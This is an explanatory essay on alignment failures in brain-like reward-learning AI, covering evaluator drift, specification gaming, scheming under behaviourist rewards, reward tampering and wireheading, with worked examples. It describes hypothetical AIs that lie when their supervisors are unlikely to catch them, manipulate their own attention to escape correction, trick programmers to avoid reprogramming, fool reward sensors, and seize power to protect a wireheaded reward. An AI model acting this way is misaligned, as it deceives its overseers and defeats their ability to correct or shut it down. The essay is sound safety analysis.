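A steady push in one direction is more dangerous than random noise. If each step adds a fixed amount b to the error, the average error settles at b/(pα), which grows in proportion to 1/p rather than its square root. A push of 0.001, a tenth the size of the noise, produces an average error of 0.01 if every step has a grounded update. If only one step in 10,000 has one, the average error is 100.

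The size of the learned system does not appear in these formulas, but it can affect p. If the system comes to hold 100 times as many separate values while innate signals arrive at the same rate, each value gets a hundredth as many corrections and its spread becomes ten times as large. With shared connections, one correction could improve many values at once, but sharing connections is a form of function approximation, which is one of the conditions for a runaway.

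A larger planner also compares more plans, so it finds more of the overestimated ones, though this effect is mild. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the average overestimate from about 2.5 to about 3.9 times the spread. Carrying out the chosen plan may also correct its score if the steering subsystem can sense the result.

### When the concepts change

The scores can change even if the evaluator itself doesn't, because its inputs come from a world model that is still learning. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes discusses the extreme case, an "ontological crisis", in which part of the world model has to be rebuilt on a new foundation. For example, a religious person whose main goal is to get into heaven may lose their faith and find that the goal no longer refers to anything.

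Byrnes's AI example is a system with the goal "do what I, the human, want you to do". At first it models the person as having one consistent set of wants. Later it learns that people's wants are contradictory and depend on context, and that their brains are made of neurons, which makes it unclear what the goal refers to. Such a crisis could come late. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and converts to panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. That belief might lead it to value human lives no more than rocks.

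Predictor drift differs from the other kinds of drift because it can change a score without any update to the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator gives a weight of 5 to the concept "person", and the world model replaces that concept with a new one whose weight starts at 0. The score falls from 5 to 0. If innate signals still respond to people, grounded updates at a rate of 0.1 need 22 repetitions to bring the error below 0.5. At one update a week, that takes about five months, during which the AI plans with the wrong score. If no innate signal responds, the score stays at 0.

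Starting from zero is only one possibility. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that an AGI might also form a more or less random preference, or dislike every option and do nothing. People in a strange moral situation can keep consulting their innate social reactions as they think it through. He thinks this makes it easy for them to overrate how well a concept such as "human flourishing" would extend to new cases, because when they ask whether something counts as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them. An AGI without those innate reactions would have to rely on associations it had already learned.

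One commenter doubted that the difference is that large, since language models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes replied that these models learned mainly by imitating human text, which he does not expect brain-like AGI to do. The commenter also doubted that people cope well with entirely new concepts, and pointed out that modern morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian. That seems right, and it makes humans a weaker standard of safety. Innate reactions may stop people from becoming indifferent to each other, but they have not kept human values fixed.

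### More grounding and more replay

The most direct remedy for drift is to have the steering subsystem correct the evaluator more often. This helps with a runaway, random drift and changed concepts, but halving the random spread takes four times as many grounded updates. If those updates depend on human judgement, the data is expensive and people can't always tell whether the AI did the right thing, as Byrnes notes in *The technical alignment problem*.

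A correction can also attach to the wrong concept. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. The pain is a real innate signal, but it makes the victim nervous around Jessa. More frequent signals would not help until the victim's world model could distinguish the twins.

Replay gets more learning out of each innate signal. If the evaluator repeats every grounded update ten times from memory, each signal removes 69% of the error instead of 10%. In the random-drift example with p = 0.0001, this reduces the spread from 2.3 to about 1.05. Even unlimited replay could not bring the spread below σ/√p, which is 1.0 here, because replaying old memories cannot correct errors that arise before the next innate signal.

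Replay trains the evaluator on past events, which can be out of date. If the bakery changes its recipe, replaying the first delicious bite slows down the correction. Heavy replay may also give a single event too much weight, and because it is off-policy training, it can contribute to a runaway. In a brain, the learned system also stores the memory and could alter it.

All this assumes that a closer match to the innate signals is an improvement, but Byrnes's main point in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is that it may not be. Every grounded update brings the evaluator closer to the reward function as people wrote it, including its mistakes. For instance, if the reward depends on a human's approval, a very accurate evaluator will give a high score to forcing that human to approve. Updates that prevent drift can therefore also encourage gaming of the reward.

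### When to stop updating

Another remedy is to freeze the evaluator by setting its learning rate to zero. This stops runaways and most random drift, and prevents the evaluator from learning more of the reward function's loopholes. The AI could still learn facts, since the world model learns separately. Similarly, a person who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda usually wants the same things as before.

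The evaluator starts out random, so its designers have to let it learn for a while and then choose when to stop. Byrnes thinks a single stopping time is too crude. It would work if the evaluator learned what its designers meant before it learned the loopholes, but it may learn the loopholes first. "Don't get caught being misleading" is no more complicated than "don't be misleading", and Byrnes expects an AI to learn it first because getting caught is what visibly annoys people. If so, there would be no right time to stop.

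Freezing also preserves whatever errors the evaluator has at the time. How the AI turns out then depends on the course of training, which Byrnes regards as a minor problem, though it makes the AI harder to predict. If an AI maximises reward, people can at least examine the reward function and consider what would score highly. If it has a frozen evaluator, its aims may depend on which experiences came first, or even on the random numbers used in training.

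Byrnes thinks the major problem is that concepts change, because a frozen evaluator cannot adapt when the world model gives it new inputs. Designers could freeze the world model too, but Byrnes thinks an AGI has to keep learning about the world to do anything important. Some researchers hope to find goals so precise that no discovery could make them ambiguous. He does not rule this out, but he knows of no goal that is precise in every possible future, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other AIs.

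Some people expect an AI with a frozen evaluator to scheme against humans and cause their extinction, while others expect it to go wrong gradually or to bring about a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcomes, but admits that this is mostly a feeling without a crisp argument.

A more selective approach blocks some updates and allows others. Designers might find the concept of human flourishing inside the AI, give it a very high value by hand, and prevent any other desire from becoming comparably strong. Byrnes proposed a plan like this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it. The chosen concept can still change as the AI learns.

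He thinks human compassion uses a subtler selective pause in learning. On his theory, the innate detectors for other people train a predictor that always produces output, but whose learning rate is zero unless those detectors are active. This would explain why most people do not gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though doing so often benefits them and brings no immediate punishment.

One commenter thought Byrnes was too generous to people, and attributed more of their good behavior to police and to our dependence on one another. Byrnes largely agreed, since his argument only requires that some people behave well when nobody can catch them. Even if such people exist, that does not show that a pause in learning is why they behave well.

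The same mechanism can protect a false belief. If the idea of a spider causes intense fear, a person's body reacts as though the spider were dangerous, and no innate signal indicates that garden spiders are harmless. The writer Scott Alexander calls this kind of belief a "trapped prior". Byrnes thinks it may survive thousands of harmless encounters, and that correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. A designer who pauses updates to protect an AI's compassion would risk also protecting its mistakes about whom to care for.

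Byrnes offers no solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison". Another commenter added that there may be no safe middle setting, because an AI can have both problems at once. Under the drift formula, this could happen because an evaluator gets many corrections about things the steering subsystem senses every day, and may learn to exploit flaws in those rewards, while its values for rarer situations are already out of date. Training for longer would make the exploitation worse, and stopping earlier would leave the outdated values uncorrected.

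## Arguments that the evaluator will game or ignore the innate signals

Gaming the innate signals and ignoring them are different failures, though people often conflate them. If the reward changes, a system that games the signals changes its behaviour, because it pursues whatever is rewarded, while one that ignores them behaves as before.

AI researchers usually call these failures "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization". In specification gaming, as *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) explains, the reward function rewards something the programmer did not want. For example, if it rewards code that passes its tests, the AI might replace the tests with ones that always pass. In goal misgeneralization, the evaluator has learned something that differs from the reward function, and the planner follows the evaluator. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses to try a highly addictive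 drug because they do not want to become an addict, even though the drug would bring a large innate reward. The refusal is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent refusing to do what it rewards.

The reward that arrives after a plan is carried out often corrects the evaluator's misgeneralization for next time. But Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late for some plans, such as the AI copying itself out of the lab.

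### Two rules with the same history

An AI can learn any of several rules that fit its past rewards equally well. For example, Byrnes writes in *The technical alignment problem* that a penalty for lying looks the same to the AI as a penalty for getting caught lying.

Suppose an AI repairs software and reports to a supervisor every week. It earns 1 point for admitting that the work is unfinished and 3 points for reporting that it is finished, but loses 10 if the supervisor discovers that the report is false. The AI's evaluator might learn that the AI loses 10 points for lying, or it might learn that the AI loses 10 points for getting caught.

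| Episode | Reward | Score if "lying costs 10" | Score if "getting caught costs 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully reports unfinished work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truthfully reports finished work | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Falsely reports finished work; supervisor finds out | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| New case: falsely reports finished work; nobody can find out | 3 | −7 | 3 |

Both evaluators predict the rewards in the familiar episodes perfectly, but they lead to different choices in the new case. An AI whose evaluator assigns a penalty of 10 to lying admits that the work is unfinished, because it expects a reward of 1 for admitting this and −7 for lying. If the evaluator instead assigns that penalty to getting caught, the AI lies, because it expects to go undetected and receive 3.

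Up to this point the history fits both rules equally well. That changes if the AI makes a false report, perhaps by mistake, and nobody notices. The reward is 3, so the evaluator that predicted −7 was wrong by 10 points. With the learning rate of 0.25 from the cake example, its score for an undetectable lie rises to −4.5. After six such episodes the score is 1.2, which is higher than its score for honesty, so the reward has trained the AI out of the rule its designer wanted.

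Supervisors don't have to catch every lie to prevent this. If the AI cannot tell which lies they will catch, a lie earns 3 − 10q on average, where q is the chance of getting caught, and honesty earns more whenever q is above 0.2. But even a supervisor who catches 90% of lies overall can still fail to deter some. If the AI learns that the supervisor hardly reads the reports on Friday afternoons and catches only 5% of lies then, a lie at that time earns 2.5 on average, which is more than honesty earns. So the detection rate has to be above 0.2 in the cases where the AI would choose to lie, and a clever AI will be good at finding cases where it is lower.

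### Behaviourist rewards and scheming

Byrnes develops this problem into a general argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the AI's visible behaviour and the state of the world, and not on what the AI is thinking. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and dismissed talk of thoughts. Nearly all reward functions in AI research fit the definition, including points for winning at chess or balancing a pole. Reward models that companies train on examples of good and bad answers also fit it, because they score only the text a language model produces. A curiosity reward, which depends on what the AI finds surprising, is one of the few exceptions.

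Byrnes argues that a powerful AI trained this way will eventually scheme, meaning it will pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible. An AI that behaves perfectly because it never finds such a chance still counts as scheming.

Byrnes first argues that an AI could earn a high reward by getting a copy of itself out of the lab, whatever the reward function measures. The copy could gather money and computing power and use them to help the original. If the AI's task is to write scientific papers, for example, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because training does not find every strategy that would work.

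The argument continues that the AI might come to want this through training. It can only learn to follow rules by sometimes breaking them. Because supervisors will miss some violations, the behavior that training consistently rewards is following the rules unless the AI can get away with breaking them. The change can be gradual. An AI might start by leaving out something barely worth mentioning, then become hard to understand, and eventually hide evidence of what it did.

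In the comments, Byrnes compares the AI to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then says he would like to go to outer space. The child means it. His parents can easily stop him from going, but to prevent the wish they would have to keep him off every hill and tree. Similarly, Byrnes thinks an AI that has benefited from trivial violations would like to commit enormous ones.

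This is the weakest step. The analogy shows that a desire can extend far beyond the experiences that produced it, but not that this one will. Byrnes himself describes a case where a desire doesn't extend that far. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines an all-powerful being who first offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if he lets a speck of dust irritate a distant alien's eye. Nobody will ever know, and he accepts. The offers get worse each day, until he can destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses. He explains that people's innate rewards respond to their own thoughts, so his would penalise him even though nobody was watching, while a behaviourist reward would not penalise an AI. If he is wrong about how human social instincts work, the example might instead show that learned values can stop a bad habit from spreading.

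Byrnes was once less sure of this view. He opens *Self-dialogue*, a longer version from February 2025, by saying that he had long felt confused about whether such rewards would lead to scheming.

### Objections to the scheming argument

One natural response is to set traps, or "honeypots", in which the AI appears able to misbehave unseen, and to punish it when it does. Byrnes thinks developers should use honeypots to check an AI but shouldn't expect them to change what it wants, because a punished AI learns to recognise traps. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught escaping several times. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will try to escape again. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad but still likes good scones.

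That seems right for an AI that already distinguishes between breaking a rule and getting caught. But the prisoner wanted freedom long before anyone punished him, whereas an AI that met honeypots before it understood that it could be unobserved might learn simply to dislike breaking rules. It would then have to keep that dislike as it learned which violations go unnoticed, and the worked example shows how a few successful lies could wear it away.

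A related hope is that training will favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" because it is simpler. Byrnes replies that learned evaluators handle exceptions easily. For example, a game-playing program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He accepts that simplicity could decide between the two rules if they worked equally well for the AI, but they no longer do once it has profited from an undetected violation.

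Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that each reward is based on what the AI did over a limited period, currently a short one, so training should encourage a grab for power only if it pays off within that period. Shah thought the conclusion should be closer to "this might happen" than "this is doomed". Byrnes answered that people can plan beyond the period their rewards cover, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the reward period for AIs to grow anyway, perhaps to a year or ten years, because many valuable tasks take that long.

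The boy's plan is good evidence that a brain-like planner can look further ahead than its training did, but not that its plans will involve seizing power, so Shah's point about confidence still seems fair. Developers could also deliberately shorten the period by rewarding each step based on whether an overseer approves of it rather than on its later results. Byrnes rejects this mainly because he doubts that such an AI would be capable enough.

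Shah also objected to Byrnes's argument that AI assistants helping with supervision could not catch every violation. He replied that they only have to be good enough that the AI in training cannot systematically exploit them, and he accused Byrnes of assuming that hostile AIs are flawless while helpful ones are full of weaknesses. Byrnes conceded part of this and rewrote his text. He now grants that good assistants might stop an AI from sliding far towards serious misconduct, but he still thinks it would learn to want to avoid getting caught. In the example, Shah's standard amounts to keeping q above 0.2 wherever the AI might lie. That is far easier than catching every lie, though nobody knows whether it is possible when the AI is cleverer than its supervisors.

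A different commenter proposed that the AI estimate its uncertainty about each plan's value and subtract, say, five standard deviations from the score. A wild new plan would then look bad until the AI had found a safe way to test it. This addresses Byrnes's objection that an AI that penalised all unfamiliar plans would never have an original idea. It would also reduce the overestimates that come from comparing many plans. It would do little about the undetected lie, because the AI has told such lies before and knows how much reward they bring.

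Some critics object that companies already train language models on human feedback, and the resulting models do not try to seize power. Byrnes replied in 2025 that those models got most of their abilities from imitating text, and that training on feedback was too weak to produce new ones. He was more worried about training on tasks that a computer can mark, which had already produced models that lied and cheated. This part of the dispute depends on evidence about real systems, which changes quickly.

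One reader asked whether the argument applies equally to imperfect rewards that do depend on thoughts, since an AI might learn to fake the thoughts. Byrnes partly agreed. He had already admitted he had not explained exactly how the argument fails for human social instincts, and called this the main unsatisfying aspect of the piece.

### Choosing what to learn from

An AI needs only to learn from its rewards to game them. To ignore them over the long run, it has to avoid learning from them, and a system that can think about its own mind might manage this without altering any hardware.

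The evaluator changes its scores for whatever the AI is thinking about when the innate signal arrives. This is why someone who is punched by one twin, but thinks it was the other, can come to fear the wrong twin. *The technical alignment problem* raises the possibility that an AI that could not set its scores directly could still cause such mistakes deliberately, by choosing what to think about when a signal arrives.

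Suppose one Thought Assessor predicts only the 10-point penalty for a false report. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the active concepts. Whenever the supervisor catches a lie, the AI concentrates on the supervisor's bad mood, with strength 1, and barely thinks about the lie, with strength 0.1. The weights for both concepts start at zero, and each correction changes a concept's weight in proportion to its strength. The weights stop changing when the prediction reaches −10, at about −9.9 for the bad mood and −1 for lying.

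The error is now zero, so further punishment changes nothing. When the supervisor is cheerful and the AI thinks directly about lying, it expects to lose 1 point instead of 10. A false report therefore scores about 3 − 1 = 2, which is higher than the score for an honest one.

The trick works only if the AI sees the penalty coming or controls its attention very quickly, and an innate reflex might force its attention onto the cause. People seem to have only indirect control of this kind. They can talk themselves into liking something, but it takes effort and often fails. An AI might find it easier, particularly if it could edit its own code.

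Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, found related problems in agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent may push the learning process in a direction it prefers, or refuse to learn at all. Their agents have no fixed steering subsystem, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but both designs have the weakness that the agent can choose actions based on how they will change what it later wants.

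### Why an AI might resist having its values changed

Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a motive to interfere with its own learning, even without an instinct for self-preservation, if the AI can see that changing the goal would make it harder to achieve. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening a laptop to reprogram it. The evaluator gives a low score to the thought of allowing this, because the AI would stop working on cancer and a cure would become less likely. It gives a higher score to a plan to trick the programmer.

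Byrnes separates wanting something from wanting to want it. An AI might value obeying the law but dislike having that value, and would then have a reason to get rid of it. He expects the two kinds of desire to agree by default, because an AI that wants to obey the law can see that it will obey more reliably if it keeps wanting to. People often have desires they wish they didn't have, and he thinks this nearly always comes from pride or shame about how others see them. Human-like social instincts might therefore make these conflicts more common in an AI.

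Resistance isn't certain, though. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes argues that an AI that valued human flourishing would not trick itself into believing that flourishing was already everywhere, because it would judge the idea by its current values. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, he says, he wouldn't convince himself that the moon was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. But according to a note beside this passage, humans deceive themselves all the time. Many people also welcome changes in their values as they get older.

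A "corrigible" AI would accept correction because it wants people to stay informed, in control and able to switch it off. Byrnes thinks the safety of a brain-like AGI depends on what he calls a "terrifying handoff". Early in training, the AI's values are close to random, but it is too incompetent to interfere with how they change. Later it is competent enough to interfere, so to be safe it must by then understand the process and approve of it. He leaves out training processes that even a highly intelligent AI could not manipulate, because he considers them unrealistic.

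The AI has to become corrigible before it becomes able to resist, and nothing in the design guarantees that order. Developers may also be unable to tell when it has become corrigible, since an AI that cannot resist and one that does not want to will both accept corrections. They could make small, harmless changes to its values and see whether it objects, but an AI that recognised the test could accept the small changes and resist a large one later.

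### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Some researchers have had a simpler worry, that an AI trained on reward will care about reward itself. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For a pizza lover, that would mean choosing the reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal.

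Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is thinking mostly about rubbish, so training strengthens its habits of finding and binning rubbish. Later the robot works out what the button does, and considers pressing it. It can predict that doing so would make it care about the button and neglect the rubbish. Judged by its present values, that is a bad result, so it leaves the button alone. (An accidental press early in training would strengthen button-pressing, so Turner would keep the button out of reach until the robot could foresee the effects.)

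Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not have to produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not mainly care about that. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. He also rejects appeals to mathematical proofs that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward, because those proofs assume that the agent explores everything. A person who met their conditions would have to travel across the world to try cocaine if it were rewarding enough.

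If Turner is right, there is less reason to expect an AI to seize its reward signal, but more reason to expect it to ignore the signal. The robot refuses to press the button because doing so would change its values, and it would have the same reason to refuse a new reward function from its programmers. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope writes in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button to protect its values from changes it didn't endorse.

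For Turner this need not be bad, because he wants to use reward to build good values, and an AI that had acquired them would be right to protect them. But the steering subsystem would no longer control that AI, so its designers would have to get the values right before then.

The argument leaves most of the concern about gaming in place. An AI can lie on Friday afternoons because it has learned that such lies turn out well, without caring about reward or even having a concept of it. Byrnes says explicitly that his case for scheming does not depend on the AI wanting reward for its own sake.

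### Later replies to Turner

Turner added a note in 2023 saying his essay was about "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without using a learned world model to plan. This restriction matters because a brain-like AGI would plan with a world model and have an evaluator trained specifically to predict reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question posted to an online forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

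Part of the argument still applies to Byrnes's design. The planner follows the evaluator's current scores, and those scores can conflict with information in the world model. Most people know that cocaine causes intense pleasure, but reading about it does not make them addicts. Byrnes would say that a brain-like agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward, whereas Turner said that it won't.

Turner's robot is most likely to keep its values if reward and the task nearly always go together. In the reporting example, they conflict every Friday. An AI that chooses actions by how many points they will earn gets 3 points, and one that chooses by whether the work is finished gets 1. Such gaps across many kinds of task would favour thinking about the reward, unless the AI noticed what was happening and avoided those situations.

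Olli Järviniemi wrote a favourable review of the essay, retracted it, and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still agrees that it is not true by definition that agents pursue reward, but he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that language models that cheat on coding tasks are finding unintended solutions, which is different from valuing the reward signal itself. But he withdraws one of his original arguments, which assumed that an agent would form other values before it had any idea what reward was. Language models have already read about reward when their reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch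 would fit his original assumption better, unless it read about AI training while its values were still forming.

One reader saw little practical difference between an AI that wants the reward signal and one that wants whatever would earn it. Another replied that developers who expected a true reward-seeker should focus on making the reward function hard to tamper with. A third thought that people avoid drugs mostly because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime, and that many would stimulate their own reward circuits if they could do it reliably. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that their risks differ.

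The worst case for control may be an AI that games the signals first and ignores them later. Suppose lax supervision teaches the AI that undetected lies are rewarded, and the developers then introduce much better checks. An AI that was only gaming the signals would tell some lies, get caught and learn from the penalties. An AI that also wanted to keep its values could be honest wherever the new checks might catch it. It would then receive no penalties, so no grounded update would lower the high score it gives to undetected lies.

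## Arguments about the learned system shaping its own steering inputs

An AI can game or ignore its innate signals without changing the inputs the steering subsystem uses to compute them. It may also be able to change those inputs. A brain-like design has to allow this to some extent, because the steering subsystem cannot read concepts and can respond to something absent or abstract only if the learned system supplies a prediction.

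In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes explains why it is useful for learned predictions to feed into the steering subsystem. The genome can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for a spider that someone has reason to believe is behind the sofa. If the penalty came only from seeing a spider, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn that unseen spiders are fine. In Byrnes's theory, a predictor trained on visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, and the steering subsystem turns that response into a real penalty.

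The same arrangement creates a risk because, as Byrnes points out, the planner's search for thoughts that score well is also a search for thoughts that distort the scoring. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to cheat.

### Three routes

The learned system can also influence its steering inputs internally, through predictions and imagined scenes. Byrnes cannot cry at will, but he can summon a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He also suspects that people reward themselves thousands of times a day by briefly imagining how they look to their friends. This reward is much weaker than the reward from real approval. If it were as strong, people would have less reason to earn real approval.

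In the external route, the learned system acts on the world so that the steering subsystem's sensors misreport. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They count virtual reality as a human version of this.

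The direct way for a learned system to shape its steering inputs is to change the reward code or its output, as when a rat presses a lever to stimulate its own brain. The purpose isn't always to get more reward. Byrnes notes that some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects, and describes this as essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their learned values.

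*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that preventing wireheading requires an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. Good security might block the direct route to that control, at least for a while, but it can't fully block the internal route, because a brain-like steering subsystem relies on the learned system's predictions.

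### Which arrows create an incentive

Everitt and his co-authors look for designs in which an agent has no reason to tamper, however capable it is. They draw each design as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, but such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason to influence it.

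Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

(diamond value × diamonds in the area) + (rock value × rocks in the area)

The designers want diamonds to have a value of +1 and rocks a value of −1, but the code initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can flip either value by standing on a certain tile. If the agent passes the user, the user sets both values correctly.

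Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. If it accepts the correction and delivers the diamond, it earns 1. If it avoids the user and delivers the rocks, it earns 2. If it also flips the diamond value and delivers everything, it earns 3, although the intended reward for that result is −1. The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the world, but the problem is that it can also earn reward by changing the reward code.

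One remedy is for the agent to judge every imagined future by today's reward code. Changing the code then can't directly make a plan look better. But if the agent foresees that its later actions will follow whatever code is in place by then, a change can still affect a plan's score indirectly, by altering those actions and their effects on the world. The agent therefore has a reason to stop the user from changing its present code. The designers can remove that reason by making the agent plan as though today's code will govern all its later actions.

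Another remedy is to have the agent treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent then has an incentive to make those corrections as informative as possible.

| How the agent judges plans | What it does in the grid | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Makes both values +1 and collects everything | Tampers with the code |
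| By today's code, foreseeing changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| By today's code, ignoring changes to it | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Does not protect the code from accidents |
| By its estimate of the intended reward | Goes straight to a user it trusts | May interrogate the user by force, or dismiss a genuine correction |

A brain-like AGI seems closest to the agent that foresees changes and resists correction. Its planner uses the evaluator's present scores, and its world model is good enough to predict how those scores might change. Byrnes's cancer-curing AI, which tricks its programmer to avoid being reprogrammed, behaves this way. An agent that ignores future changes would be safer in this respect, but someone would have to work out how to keep a planner that understands itself from using that knowledge in its plans.

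The results also depend on assumptions, such as that the reward code affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the code, an agent might want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Fooling the sensors

In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward code share a camera that shows only four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal. Judging plans by the current reward code does not prevent this, because that code rewards the fake diamonds too.

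Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has a weaker net incentive to tamper with the reward code's camera if it uses the same camera itself, because covering the lens would also blind the agent. If the reward code has its own camera, the agent can spoil that one and still see where it is going.

This is awkward for Byrnes, who wants the steering subsystem to have separate senses. Separate senses give it evidence that the learned system's predictions cannot override, but the AI also loses less by corrupting that evidence. A designer could reduce the problem by making the AI depend on the same sensors for its own work, but the steering subsystem's evidence would then be less independent.

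In principle, a reward function with access to the full history of actions and observations can always be written to reward the agent only for doing the task, provided some fixed procedure reliably does it. In the grid, it could give a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. This doesn't help in practice, because anyone who could write such a reward function could program the steps directly.

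As a more practical remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to base the reward on what the agent believes. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still keep track of where the real ones are, so its beliefs can reveal the trick. But the reward code has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that a diamond is in the goal area and represents this as (0.9, 0.1). If further training changes the representation of that belief to (0.1, 0.9), a fixed reward function will interpret it as only 10% confidence.

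The world model of a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so its representations could shift throughout the AGI's life. Thought Assessors can relearn how to translate these representations for the steering subsystem, but they are also part of the learned system. Belief-based rewards therefore guard against the AGI influencing its steering inputs through the outside world by relying more on Thought Assessors, which the learned system could also influence.

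### The wireheading dilemma

Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that the direct route leads to a Catch-22. An evaluator that predicts rewards perfectly will give a very high score to a plan to seize the reward signal, but one that predicts them imperfectly is by definition misaligned with the reward function.

Suppose an AI earns 10 points for finishing a task. It could instead try to overwrite its reward register, which holds up to 1,000 points. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the AI loses 100 points if it fails. The expected reward is

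0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 450

A perfect evaluator scores the takeover attempt at 450 and the task at 10, so the AI attempts the takeover. It would prefer the task only if the takeover's chance of success were below 10%.

Now suppose the evaluator scores the attempt to overwrite the register at −50. The AI does the task, as its designers want, but the score is 500 points below the accurate value of 450. A compromise doesn't help much, because moving just 12% of the way from −50 to 450 already brings the score to 10, level with honest work. If the AI ever overwrites the register by accident, the prediction error is 1,050. With a learning rate of 0.25, that single success raises the score from −50 to about 212.

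Byrnes proposes judging an update to the evaluator by whether it brings the scores closer to what the designer intended, rather than by whether it makes the predictions more accurate. By this standard, an update that makes "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem" more attractive is bad even though it improves the predictions, and designers need to prevent it.

People seem to do something like this. Byrnes has read about cocaine but never tried it, and the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. He also avoids cigarettes to avoid addiction, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. An AI with good values could similarly stay away from its reward register, though one with bad values could use the same method to avoid being corrected.

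The order of learning may also help. Once "finishing the task" predicts the 10 points, no prediction error is left to make "having a full register" attractive. Byrnes expects this to weaken the desire for reward but not remove it. He thinks nearly everyone wants to feel good to some extent, though most people also care about other things.

The way out solves the logical puzzle. Today's reward code would assign 0 to an overwritten register and −100 to a failed attempt, for an average of −50. An evaluator that scored the attempt at −50 would therefore correctly predict the average reward under today's code. Everitt's agents that judge plans by today's code rely on the same distinction.

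It does not yet give designers a method. A brain-like evaluator learns from the signals that arrive, so after a successful takeover it would train on the signal of 1,000. To block that update, the steering subsystem would have to recognise that the plan was a takeover, which its fixed rules can't do without help from the learned system. Judging plans by today's code would also leave the external route open, because that code rewards a convincing fake.

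One commenter prefers an evaluator that matches the reward, despite a risk of wireheading that they consider low. They think developers can build robust reward functions from large datasets that reflect human values, and they worry more that a misaligned evaluator would undo that work. Better data would reduce gaming by improving what the reward code measures, but an AI that can overwrite the register holding the reward could bypass that code.

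Byrnes also argues that a wireheading AI would be more dangerous than a person on a drug high. Before it started, it would realise that people were likely to switch it off and repair the fault, so it might first seize the power supply or build a "bodyguard AI" to protect itself.

### Capping the reward

Limiting the reward reduces the incentive to seize it. If the register could hold only 12 points, the attempt above would have an expected reward of −44. If success were certain, however, the attempt would still yield 12 points rather than 10. Innate signals such as hunger have a natural limit of this kind, because eating brings no further relief once the stomach is full.

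In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a limit protects a task. Simulated agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening things. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agents earned reward by reducing the sum of the squared needs. Rises in need cancelled the reward for later relief, so no agent could gain more than the starting sum, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, in an episode.

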